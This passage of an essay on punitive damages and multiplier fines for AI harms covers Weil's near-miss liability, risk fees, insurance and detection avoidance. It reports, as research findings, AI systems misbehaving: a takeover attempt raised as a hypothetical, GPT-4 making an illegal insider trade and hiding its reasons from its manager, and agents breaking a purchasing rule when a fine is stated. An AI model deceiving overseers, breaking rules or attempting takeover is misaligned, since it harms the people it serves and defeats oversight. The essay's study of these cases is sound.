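Weil's other safeguard is the elasticity term, which makes damages depend on how much precautions against the near miss also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the system can cause two kinds of near miss, equally likely and equally harmful. Precautions against the first kind reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so its elasticity is 1. Precautions against the second don't reduce that risk, so its elasticity is 0. If each kind has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, the formula charges 10 billion for the first and nothing for the second, and the developer cannot lower its expected punitive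 damages by eliminating the second.

This safeguard only divides N among different kinds of near miss. If there is just one kind, EP equals EA, and the ratio is 1 no matter how weak the link with the catastrophe is. The elasticity also depends on the precaution. In the table, it is 0 for the patch and 1 for the repair, although both prevent the same near miss. A court would have to decide which elasticity to use, and Weil concedes that the most cost-effective precautions against compensable harm may not reduce the catastrophic risk to the same degree.

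The penalty ceiling also limits recalculation. The charge after the patch is 100 billion, but this developer can pay only 50 billion. It therefore expects to pay a ten-thousandth of 50 billion, or 5 million. Adding the 1 million cost of the patch brings the total to 6 million, less than the 9 million for the deeper repair, so the developer goes back to suppressing the warnings.

### Risks that give no warning

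By the same arithmetic, the charge is collectable only if the chance of a near miss is at least N/F, which here is 10 million divided by 50 billion, or one in 5,000. If the catastrophe comes without any near miss, the expected charge is zero at any level of risk.

Weil accepts that the rule works badly if developers and insurers can be confident that near misses are very unlikely, and writes that other policies might then be necessary. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but he says in the AXRP interview that he does not know how likely different kinds of harm are, or whether some failures have no related near misses.

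The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the hardest case, a system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil answers that a dangerous system might attempt a takeover and fail, or might have such short-term goals that the prospect of being caught doesn't deter it. He adds that even if one system would produce no near misses, a very similar one might, so the developer would still have a reason to guard against near misses. That reason holds only if the developer cannot tell in advance which kind of system it has.

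The rule can change a company's behaviour even if few or no near misses occur, because companies respond to the expectation of paying. But it applies only when somebody has suffered a compensable injury. An incident like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where a project's maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, can reveal a serious risk without leaving anyone with substantial damages to claim.

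### What the court would have to estimate

N is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the penalty for each near miss in the example should be 100 billion euros instead of 10 billion. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and then the chance that a capable system would take it. If both are one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe by that route is one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the routes evaluators identify gives a minimum, since they will not have thought of every route.

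The risk estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it trained or deployed the system, which makes it harder to use the near miss as evidence. Weil argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to estimate the risk, because it has seen how the system failed. But he also says that evaluators should not raise their estimate merely because the near miss happened, since the developer could not have known that it would. He takes a middle position in the AXRP interview, where he says that the way the system failed can show what the developer knew or should have known.

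Weil thinks that juries need only be roughly right, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. This holds while a company can pay every award. Suppose the correct charge is 40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award 10 billion or 70 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with 50 billion pays an average of only 30 billion, because it pays the low award in full and only 50 billion of the high one.

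The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Punitive damages would rise by a set formula with the number of items an incident matched. Weil considers that formula arbitrary. He also doubts that it would remove much discretion, because many items are matters of degree. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if somebody found one whose inputs juries could estimate.

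American law on damages for death could also distort N. In almost every state, these damages leave out the value of life to the person who died. They cover losses such as medical bills, pain before death and the survivors' loss of support. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a sudden and painless human extinction at zero, because there would be no bills, pain or survivors. Weil doesn't expect courts to go that far, but he would like statutes to count the value of the lost life.

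Estimates of N also depend on developers' own research. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and he calls for regulation before harm occurs. Weil's rule could worsen this problem, because an internal test that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could become a plaintiff's best evidence.

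### What the law would have to change

In Weil's drug trial, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages, far above the single-digit ratios that the US Supreme Court normally accepts. Weil would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and apply strict liability to dangerous AI systems. Under fault-based liability, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and there may not be one if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

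He thinks courts could accept strict liability without departing radically from existing law, but he does not expect them to rewrite the rules on punitive damages. He notes in the AXRP interview that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's advice on those rules. That leaves legislation, and he concedes that legislatures almost always limit liability when they reform it. But he thinks they may come to see liability as a moderate option if they ever consider banning or pausing AI development.

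Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another podcast interview, the bills would make a developer strictly liable when its system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated it. Such a law would help victims of a near miss recover their own losses, but charging the developer for the catastrophe it risked would require a further change. Weil was still proposing that charge in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

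### Trout's objections and a fee paid in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's proposal. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Harms correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without all the available information. Developers would learn little from an occasional huge award about what to fix, so they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

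The worry about estimates is the weakest objection to Weil's proposal because, as Weil replies, any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size. The last objection is harder to answer. A developer that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 10 billion euro award could spend 5 million euros on lawyers to halve the likely award, and do as well financially as if it had spent the same amount on halving the risk.

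Trout would make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and in return the government would cover losses that nobody can insure. In the running example, a correctly priced fee would be 10 million euros, which the developer could easily afford. Halving the risk would save it 5 million, whether or not any near misses happened. Suppressing warnings would save it money only if this also misled the people who set the fee. For extinction, the promised cover is worthless, since governments could not pay either, but the fee would still discourage the risk as a tax does.

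Setting the fee is difficult because it must be done before anything has gone wrong. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 10% of the group will choose "one in a million" and 25% actually do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect enough of the others to do the same. Because developers gain from understating the risk, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and fining collusion heavily.

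The method rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. If most of them share a mistake, they can report it honestly and earn the bonus. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also criticises the fees in the American nuclear programme, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to be more careful. His own fee would have the same weakness if it depended only on the computing power used in training, so it has to vary with how safely each developer works.

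Weil prefers liability to taxes here because AI risk has no measurable unit like a ton of carbon dioxide. He argues that if officials could accurately measure a model's danger before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. In his version of a licensing system, the regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover to match. The developer could release the model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or its investors to put up enough capital.

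Requiring insurance mainly helps with developers who think the danger is exaggerated. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of a near miss at one in a million. It expects a 10 billion euro charge to cost it 10,000 euros, and ignores the charge. An insurer that puts the chance at one in a thousand will ask for a premium of at least 10 million euros. The developer has to pay this before it releases the model, even if it thinks the insurer is wrong.

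However, the insurer would pay for near misses but lose at most the policy limit in a catastrophe, so it has the same reason as the developer to favour a cheap patch, unless the charge rises as near misses become rarer. A rising charge is harder to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the classic conditions for insurability. A 10 billion euro charge is roughly the size of the largest policies that Weil knows of, and a 100 billion euro charge is far beyond them. If a regulator demanded more cover than the market sells, only developers with enough capital of their own could release the model.

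Insurance also cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion in that group's draft that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. A liability insurer bases its premiums on what its client may have to pay, so premiums won't reflect catastrophic risk if the law imposes no liability for it. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the total cost of insuring against injury so much that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

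Several recent proposals would add money from outside the developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a structure like that of the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that a well-designed government backstop can work like a tax on risk, while a badly designed one encourages companies to take more risk.

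Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would keep the cost within the industry. If one company could not pay for the harm it did, the other leading developers would cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power and AI revenue. Five developers with 50 billion euros each could together pay 250 billion, a fortieth of the 10 trillion euro loss. If the pool also covered near-miss charges, the full charge in the example could be collected unless near misses were rarer than one in 25,000, compared with one in 5,000 without the pool.

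## Allowing for offenders who hide what they do

A developer that trains away its near misses but leaves the risk in place is hiding that risk. Companies can also hide past harms by shredding documents, coaching witnesses or keeping nothing in writing. Both are avoidance, meaning effort that lowers the detection rate without lowering the harm. In Craswell's toxic-leak example, by contrast, p fell because the firm behaved better. The multiplier makes avoidance more attractive, since a company gains more by escaping a larger fine. As Sanchirico (2006) shows in *Detection Avoidance*, cutting the chance of a fine by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to a risk-neutral offender if the fine is $100,000, and $2,000 if it is $200,000.

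### How much a company will spend on hiding

Write e for the company's spending on avoidance, in millions of euros, p(e) for the detection rate that results, and f for the fine. A company that has decided to go ahead chooses e to minimise

e + p(e) × f

Suppose that in the running example hiding works like this:

p(e) = 0.5 × exp(−0.5e)

If the company spends nothing, p is 0.5 as before. Spending 1 million lowers it to 0.30, and spending 2 million lowers it to 0.18. The company keeps spending until one more euro on hiding saves only one euro in expected fines. With this formula, that happens when the expected fine has fallen to 2 million euros, whatever the size of the fine. If the fine is 20 million, the company therefore spends 3.2 million to lower p to 0.1.

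The authority now finds that it catches only one harm in ten. It applies the multiplier principle again, divides 10 million by 0.1 and sets the fine at 100 million. The company responds by hiding better, and the authority recalculates once more. In millions of euros:

| Fine | Spending on avoidance | Detection rate | Expected fine | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 |
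| 100 | 6.4 | 0.02 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 500 | 9.7 | 0.004 | 2 | 11.7 |

Recalculating never brings the expected fine closer to 10 million, because each time the authority multiplies the fine by five, the company reduces the detection rate by the same factor.

Deterrence still grows as the fine rises, because the company's total cost rises too. If the company stands to gain 7 million, it goes ahead when the fine is 20 million but not when it is 100 million. Sanchirico counts avoidance spending as part of the effective penalty, because a euro spent on escaping a fine costs the company as much as a euro paid in fines.

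For everyone else, a fine moves money from the company to the state, while avoidance uses up labour and equipment that could have produced something. If the fine is 500 million, a company that still commits the offence wastes almost as much on hiding it as the offence causes in harm. Sanchirico thinks the real sums are large. He points out that an American association of criminal defence lawyers had 12,500 members when the country's securities regulator had about 4,000 full-time posts, though he admits that the comparison is imprecise. One alleged example of avoidance is the annual "shred day" at the chip maker Rambus.

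Each increase in the fine also adds less deterrence than the last. Once the company has chosen the level of avoidance that minimizes its total cost, a small rise in the fine increases that cost by only p times the rise. An extra million adds 100,000 euros to the total cost when the fine is 20 million, but only 4,000 euros when it is 500 million. The authority would need a fine of about 218 million to make the total cost equal the 10 million harm, and 8 million of that cost would be spending on avoidance. A company that stood to gain 12 million would still go ahead, causing 10 million of harm and wasting 8 million on avoidance, for a net loss to society of 6 million.

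### How the result depends on the ease of hiding

An authority can test whether avoidance matters. Under the multiplier principle, the company expects to pay 10 million if it doesn't hide, so spending 1 million on hiding is worthwhile only if it cuts the detection rate by more than a tenth of its current level. If the first million would cut it by only a twentieth, and spending more would cut it by no more than that per million, the company won't hide and the original fine of 20 million works as intended.

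In the first example, each million cuts p by the same percentage, however low p already is. Hiding could instead become harder as p falls. Suppose that

p(e) = 0.5/(1 + e)

so that the first million halves the detection rate, but reducing it to a tenth of its original level takes 9 million. Against a fine of 20 million, the company spends 2.2 million and p falls to 0.16. The authority recalculates the fine as 63 million, then as 112 million, and the figures settle at 200 million. At that point p is 0.05 and the expected fine is 10 million, as the principle requires.

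But the company also spends 9 million on hiding, so its total cost is 19 million. It will give up conduct that would earn it 15 million, even though that conduct would do only 10 million of harm. An authority that wanted the total cost to equal the harm should have stopped at a fine of about 60 million. Recalculation also reaches its target, and overshoots in the same way, if something outside the company's control, such as a random audit, keeps p from falling below a certain level.

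Very cheap avoidance leaves the authority with almost no deterrence. Suppose each euro spent on avoidance lowers p as much as 100 euros did in the first example. Facing a fine of 20 million euros, the company spends about 124,000 euros on avoidance, p falls to one in 1,000, and the total cost is 144,000 euros. Raising the fine to 500 million adds only 64,000 euros to the total cost. For the total cost to reach 10 million, the fine would need to have more than 200 digits. Companies waste little money on hiding, but almost every company that wants to do the harm will do it.

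Cheap hiding is less damaging if there is a limit to how far it can lower the probability of detection. If spending 100,000 euros lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.01 and further spending has no effect, a fine of 1 billion euros restores the expected fine to 10 million. The difficulty is then that a fine this large may exceed the penalty ceiling.

### Whether the highest possible fine is still best

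In Becker's model, the best policy is very high fines with very little enforcement, because fines have no social cost. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that this policy may not be best when offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught. Raising the fine then has a social cost, because the remaining offenders put more effort into hiding.

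This cost can be large enough to make the multiplier do more harm than good. Suppose the first formula for p(e) applies, enforcement is fixed, and companies' gains from a 10 million harm are spread evenly between zero and 20 million. With no fine, gains and harms cancel out on average. The highest fine that provokes no hiding is 4 million, and it leaves society 0.9 million per company better off because it stops the companies that gain least. At the multiplier's fine of 20 million, 74% of companies still go ahead, and each of them wastes 3.2 million on hiding. Society is then 0.45 million per company worse off than with no fine.

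If no company could gain more than 10 million, the conduct would never be worth its harm. Every increase in the fine would then leave society better off, and a fine of 218 million would stop the conduct completely. Avoidance is therefore a better argument against large fines when the activity is often valuable than when it almost never is, as with fraud.

The 4 million figure also depends on keeping enforcement fixed, but Becker advised cutting enforcement and raising the fine together. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the highest possible fine is still best if avoidance responds more to how often the state punishes offenders than to how severely. Suppose the state halves the detection rate for companies that do not hide and doubles the fine. In the running example, the changes cancel out exactly, so companies hide as much as before and the state saves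 money on enforcement. If hiding responded more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity, companies would hide less, and the case for the change would be even stronger.

If offenders care more about severity, they hide more, and Malik's objection applies. According to Sanchirico, Malik assumes that enforcement does not affect the productivity of avoidance. Under that assumption, the amount of hiding depends only on the fine, so replacing enforcement with a larger fine always leads to more hiding. Neither assumption is obviously right for companies in general. An authority considering a very large multiplier would need to know which one fits the harm in question.

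Langlais's result implies that a tougher policy leads to fewer arrests and may lead to more crimes, although the number of crimes may also end up closer to the ideal. *Too much or not enough crimes?*, an earlier paper by Langlais (2007), considers offenders who protect their illegal gains in case they are caught, and again finds that a fine below the maximum is never best.

Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that avoidance can be useful when a punishment costs society more than it costs the offender. Suppose an offender would pay 1 million euros to escape a prison sentence that costs society 1.5 million, counting both his loss and the expense of the prison. If he spends 1 million on avoidance instead, he suffers the same loss and is deterred just as much, but society saves half a million. Tabbach concludes that the law should sometimes encourage offenders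 to spend money on escaping punishment, and that prison terms should be as long as possible if prison is the only punishment. He accepts the case against maximum sanctions when the only punishment is a fine. Since the multiplier is normally a rule for fines and damages, his argument does little to defend it.

Sanchirico discusses two ways to keep the deterrence and reduce the waste. The first comes from Malik and requires the court to know what the offender gained. The court imposes the largest possible fine on anyone whose gain was less than the harm, and no fine on anyone else. If the fine is large enough, the only people who go ahead are those whose gain at least equals the harm, and they have no reason to hide what they did. Sanchirico objects that offenders would hide how their gains compared with the harm.

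The second, from the economist Robert Innes, is to offer a lower fine to offenders who report themselves. At a fine of 20 million, the company in the first example expects to lose 5.2 million in total if it hides its violation. If reporting costs slightly less than that, it will report. It is deterred about as much as before but spends nothing on hiding, and the state receives about 5.2 million on average instead of 2 million. But companies differ in how well they can hide, and a discount large enough to make a skilled hider report is too generous for a clumsy one. Companies might also report small violations to distract from large ones. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for the finding that disclosures to a self-reporting programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency were disproportionately of minor violations.

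### How a higher fine can lead to more harm

In the first example, a higher fine never makes a company more willing to offend. The company picks the cheapest combination of hiding and expected fines, and raising the fine cannot make that combination cheaper. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) nevertheless finds that more severe punishment, or more enforcement, can increase crime when avoidance is possible.

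This could happen, for instance, if the company decides how much harm to do and the same avoidance covers all of it. A company might be able to do two separate harms of 10 million euros each, earning 9 million from the first and 4 million from the second. For 8 million, it could set up a network of shell companies that cuts the detection rate for both from 50% to 10%.

If the fine is 10 million, with no multiplier, each harm carries an expected fine of 5 million without the network. The company does the first harm, skips the second, and makes 4 million. With the multiplier, the fine is 20 million, and neither harm is profitable without the network. If the company buys the network, the two harms earn 13 million and cost 8 million in hiding and 4 million in expected fines, leaving a profit of 1 million. The multiplier therefore reduces the company's profit but leads it to do both harms instead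 of one. The fine would have to exceed 25 million to deter the company from doing either.

In *When Tougher Antitrust Enforcement Leads to Higher Overcharge*, Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) model a similar effect in cartels. The members decide how far to raise prices and how much to spend on secrecy, and under a leniency programme any member can inform on the others in return for a lower fine. A higher fine makes staying in the cartel less attractive relative to informing, so the members have to spend more on secrecy to keep the cartel together. That lowers the detection rate, which makes a larger overcharge profitable.

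The effect depends on how the fine rises. Overcharges can increase if every cartel's fine rises by the same amount, but they fall if the fine rises more steeply with the overcharge while its general level stays the same. Raising a multiplier does both, so its overall effect in the model is ambiguous. Jensen and colleagues find that higher fines can increase overcharges only where there is a leniency programme. This is also less likely if firms keep their illegal profits after detection, because a larger overcharge then makes it more tempting to take the profits and inform on the cartel.

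A higher fine can also weaken deterrence if the authority responds by cutting enforcement. In the model in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016), offenders choose how much to hide while the authority chooses how much to spend on enforcement. A higher penalty can increase crime only if the authority spends less, which it might do because hiding makes each euro of enforcement less effective. Suppose the fine in the first example doubles to 40 million, and the authority cuts back so far that it would catch only 20% of companies that did not hide, instead of 50%. The company's total cost then falls from 5.2 million to 4.8 million, so a company that stood to gain 5 million would now commit the offence.

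In Friehe and Miceli's model, an authority that counts only the harm and its own budget would still prefer the higher fine, because the savings on enforcement exceed the extra harm. They add that citizens may want severe punishments because they consider them fair. They suggest that this could help explain why a country might have both severe punishments and a lot of crime, but they do not test the explanation on crime data.

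Nussim and Tabbach see an advantage in a different policy, making lawful activity pay better, because it reduces both crime and avoidance. At a fine of 20 million, a company that stands to gain 7 million from causing harm expects to keep 1.8 million after its costs. If it could earn 2 million from something harmless instead, it would not cause the harm and would have nothing to hide.

### Punishing the cover-up

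The law also punishes hiding, through offences such as perjury and obstruction of justice. After the Enron scandal, Congress broadened the American obstruction laws, and the commission that writes the federal sentencing guidelines increased the recommended sentences. Sanchirico argues that punishment works less well against cover-ups than against other wrongs, because punishing fraud encourages those who still commit it to hide it. Punishing the hiding then encourages them to hide that too, and so on. In one of his examples, the bank Morgan Stanley stonewalled when a court ordered it to hand over emails, and did so again when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

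Punishing every cover-up equally does not solve the problem. Suppose the fine for any cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender who has destroyed evidence could spend $1,000 to conceal the destruction, which would lower his chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points and raise his chance of a fine for the second by one. The net reduction of one percentage point saves him $4,000 in expected fines before the increase and $10,000 after it, so the higher fine gives him a stronger reason to conceal the destruction.

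To discourage this, the law would have to punish each layer of concealment more severely than the one beneath it, and courts can hardly tell the layers apart. The federal sentencing guidelines did the opposite when Sanchirico wrote. A typical first offender faced about 18 months in prison for obstruction, six more for obstructing the obstruction case, and apparently nothing for additional layers. Courts also punish concealment by making the original violation easier to prove, for example by shifting the burden of proof. Sanchirico thinks this makes things worse, because an increased chance of a penalty is a milder punishment than the penalty itself.

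Sanchirico acknowledges an effect in the other direction. People who destroy less evidence have less destruction to conceal, so a penalty that discourages the first cover-up also weakens the reason for the second. Either effect could be larger, so we can't tell from theory alone whether tougher obstruction laws lead to more concealment in total. Those laws also help deter the original wrong, because they make it harder to get away with. Sanchirico would keep them but rely on them less.

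*(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* notes that some kinds of avoidance cannot be punished, such as fighting a criminal case zealously or never creating incriminating evidence. The paper concludes that deterring the punishable kinds does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall or deter the original crime. If a legislature punishes companies for destroying records, for instance, they may stop keeping them.

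### Making hiding less effective

Sanchirico's alternative is to design investigations so that money spent on hiding achieves less. Investigators can keep notes while denying them to the person they question, which makes a detailed lie harder to sustain. Prosecutors can offer separate deals to employees who cooperate. An employee who knows this may secretly keep copies of documents his manager tells him to shred, which makes the shredding largely useless. Because neither method penalizes concealment, neither gives anyone a new reason to hide that they concealed something.

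Such methods can replace a larger multiplier. In the first example, keep the fine at 20 million euros and reduce the effect of each euro spent on hiding:

| Effect of each euro, compared with the first example | Spending on avoidance | Detection rate | Expected fine | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 million | 0.1 | 2 million | 5.2 million |
| 40% | 3.5 million | 0.25 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
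| 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 10 million | 10 million |

In the last row, hiding no longer saves the offender money, so p returns to 0.5 and the original fine is again the right size under the principle. Raising the fine instead would require a fine of 218 million euros to reach the same total cost, 8 million of which would be wasted.

The middle row illustrates Sanchirico's warning that making avoidance harder can lead offenders to put more effort into it. The company is better deterred than before, but if it still offends, it spends slightly more on hiding. Spending falls only if the change reduces what the next euro of hiding would achieve. He also expects his methods to make investigations more expensive, which the table leaves out.

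Another option is to regulate avoidance in advance, for example by taxing it. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare this with punishing avoidance afterwards and find that, where advance regulation is feasible, it reduces the incentive to hide. A tax or a record-keeping rule can apply to every company, including those not under suspicion.

### A developer that chooses not to look

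An AI developer can lower the chance that its violations are detected without destroying evidence, by choosing not to log what its systems do, not to test them for a particular harm, or not to read the logs it has. These choices resemble what Sanchirico calls evidence non-creation. The railway Union Pacific practised it when it told its accident investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence."

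Sanchirico points out that going without records is usually difficult, because people need them to remember what happened and to coordinate their work. This should discourage developers from giving up logs altogether, since engineers use them to find faults and improve the product. But a developer can keep the logs it needs for engineering and never search them for harm to outsiders, which helps it avoid detection and also saves money.

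Here is an invented example. A developer's system has a 40% chance of doing 10 million euros of harm in a year. For half a million, the developer can review its logs, find faults early and reduce that chance to 20%. The review prevents 2 million of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But it also leaves a record. If the developer reviews its logs, half of the harms that still happen end in a penalty. If it doesn't, only one in 20 do, because the victims rarely notice anything. In millions of euros:

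| | Cost to society | Developer's cost, fine of 20 | Developer's cost, fine of 200 | Developer's cost, fine recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews its logs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

At a fine of 20 million, the developer saves 2.1 million by skipping the review. Raising everyone's fine to 200 million, the right figure for a detection rate of one in 20, increases that saving to 16.5 million. No single fine would make the review save the developer money, because the review halves the chance of harm but makes any harm ten times as likely to be detected.

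In the last column, the fine is 20 million for a developer that reviews its logs and 200 million for one that does not. The developer then bears the cost to society either way, and chooses the review. The authority could get the same result by charging 10 million for a harm that the developer reports and 200 million for a harm that somebody else discovers. A reported harm is certain to end in a penalty, so its multiplier is one. Both schemes work only if the developer can pay 200 million.

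A fault-based rule would need a much smaller fine. If developers that review their logs properly owe nothing for the remaining harm, a fine just above 25 million for those that don't is enough to make the review worthwhile. Developers would also have no reason to fear what they find. But courts would have to be able to tell whether a review was done properly.

The disclosures of 2026 suggest that developers sometimes look for incidents. Anthropic reviewed its test runs of its own accord, but it was not facing a large automatic fine for each of the three incidents it found. If each had carried a fine of 20 million euros, the search would have exposed the company to 60 million euros in penalties for events that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Concern for its reputation, or the prospect that somebody else would find the incidents first, might still have justified the search. But a large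 multiplier with no allowance for self-reported harms would make such searches more expensive, which is the danger Ramakrishnan saw in liability for AI harms generally.

Requiring developers to keep logs would address part of the problem. An inspector can see that a log is missing without knowing what it would have contained, so the authority can act without first discovering the hidden harm. It is harder to require a developer to look carefully. A developer could comply with a testing rule by running tests that it expects to pass, or by searching its logs for words that its system never uses. Planting known violations in the logs would test the quality of a search, provided that the developer could not tell them from real ones and report only those.

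## Testing whether people and AI agents respond to the expected penalty

The multiplier principle assumes that a 10% chance of losing 100 euros deters as much as a certain loss of 10 euros. Only experiments can show whether this is true, and the answer may differ between people, companies and AI agents.

### Certainty and severity in people

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) cites a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for the view that the certainty of punishment often deters more reliably than its severity. Beccaria believed the same, and if he was right, a larger penalty does not fully make up for a low detection rate. But Nagin's review is mainly about crime, policing and prison. Ten years in prison may not feel ten times as bad as one year, whereas a fine of 10 million euros costs a company ten times as much as one of 1 million.

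Friehe and colleagues tested what people infer about the chance of being caught when they know only the penalty. They put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about 9 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member paid for a detection rate between 25% and 85%. A taker who got caught lost the 1,500 points and paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Potential takers knew the sanction but not the detection rate, and they could earn money by guessing the rate correctly.

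When participants chose the sanction themselves, the enforcers combined higher sanctions with higher detection rates. Only 34% of potential takers expected this, while 33% thought detection would fall as the sanction rose, and the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern. On average, their guesses about the detection rate hardly changed with the sanction.

Higher sanctions still reduced taking. One of the statistical models covers groups in which one person set the sanction and another set the detection rate. It implies that, among potential takers in these groups who expected a detection rate below 55%, about 74% would take the money at a sanction of 100 and 32% at 1,300. The figure rises to 39% at 1,900, but only 25 groups in the whole experiment faced that sanction. Expecting a high detection rate also seemed to reduce taking, though the evidence was weak. The experiment therefore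 gives no sign that certainty matters more than severity. However, it cannot show whether the two are interchangeable, because it did not offset higher sanctions with lower detection rates.

The flat guesses matter when an authority lowers the detection rate and raises the penalty to compensate. Suppose it halves the detection rate from 50% to 25% and doubles the penalty from 20 million to 40 million euros. The expected penalty is still 10 million. But companies that still believe the rate is 50% expect to pay 20 million, so the change deters too much until they learn the new rate. If the authority instead increases inspections without telling anyone, it gains no deterrence at first.

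Theory doesn't predict which way the error should go. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, discuss penalties equal to a constant divided by p, such as h/p. They argue that decades of experiments have refuted expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. In a leading alternative, cumulative prospect theory, people typically give small probabilities too much weight, but each further euro they lose hurts less than the one before.

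These two tendencies work against each other. Suppose somebody treats a 10% chance as if it were 18%, and a loss of 100 euros feels seven times as bad as a loss of 10. The 10% chance of losing 100 then weighs 0.18 × 7 = 1.26 times as much as the certain loss of 10. If the larger loss felt only five times as bad, it would weigh 0.9 times as much. Dhami and al-Nowaihi show that Becker's cheapest policy, the severest penalty with the lowest detection rate, survives under prospect theory. This doesn't establish that the multiplier works, because the penalty needed to make up for a low detection rate may be larger than h/p.

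A fine can make people behave worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late from daycare when they had to pay a fine for it. The usual explanation is that parents had treated punctuality as an obligation and now treated lateness as something they could buy. If guilt about keeping the staff waiting deters a parent as much as a 20 euro charge would, a 5 euro fine that removes the guilt weakens the overall deterrent.

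The daycare study is about the size of the penalty, not detection, because staff can hardly overlook a child who is still there at closing time. It is also weaker evidence against the multiplier than it first appears, since economists would not object to parents paying to come late if the fine covered the full cost of keeping the staff. The danger is an expected penalty that is too small to cover the harm but large enough to replace a stronger reason for obeying.

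### Twelve models choosing a supplier

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the daycare effect in AI agents. In experiments of this kind, researchers describe a rule and a penalty in the agent's instructions and see what it does. The agent usually has nothing of its own to lose, because the company it works for would pay the fine.

In an earlier experiment, first published in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn used GPT-4 as a trading agent. As Okamoto and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager, then concealed its reasons in its report. Strongly worded prohibitions made the deception less common but did not end it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

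Okamoto and colleagues gave twelve language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and asked them to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest of the five suppliers charged $2,800. The cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, so using a certified supplier cost at least $2,400 more. The instructions mentioned a regulation in one of three wordings: a command to use certified suppliers, a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation, or a statement that certification was not mandatory. They also mentioned either no fine or one of these three:

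| Fine | Likelihood, as stated to the agent | Researchers' estimate of that likelihood | Expected fine | Likelihood at which the expected fine equals the $2,400 saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 | 100% |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 50% | $2,400 | 50% |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 80% | $5,760 | 33% |

Across all combinations of wording and fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% in the least compliant model to 89.5% in the most compliant. Average compliance was 98% when the instructions contained the command and no fine. Adding the small, unlikely fine lowered it to 84%.

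Three models account for four-fifths of that drop. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, and GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100%, so Okamoto and colleagues overstate the result when they write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. Under the neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been unaffected under the command, fell from 60% to 8%.

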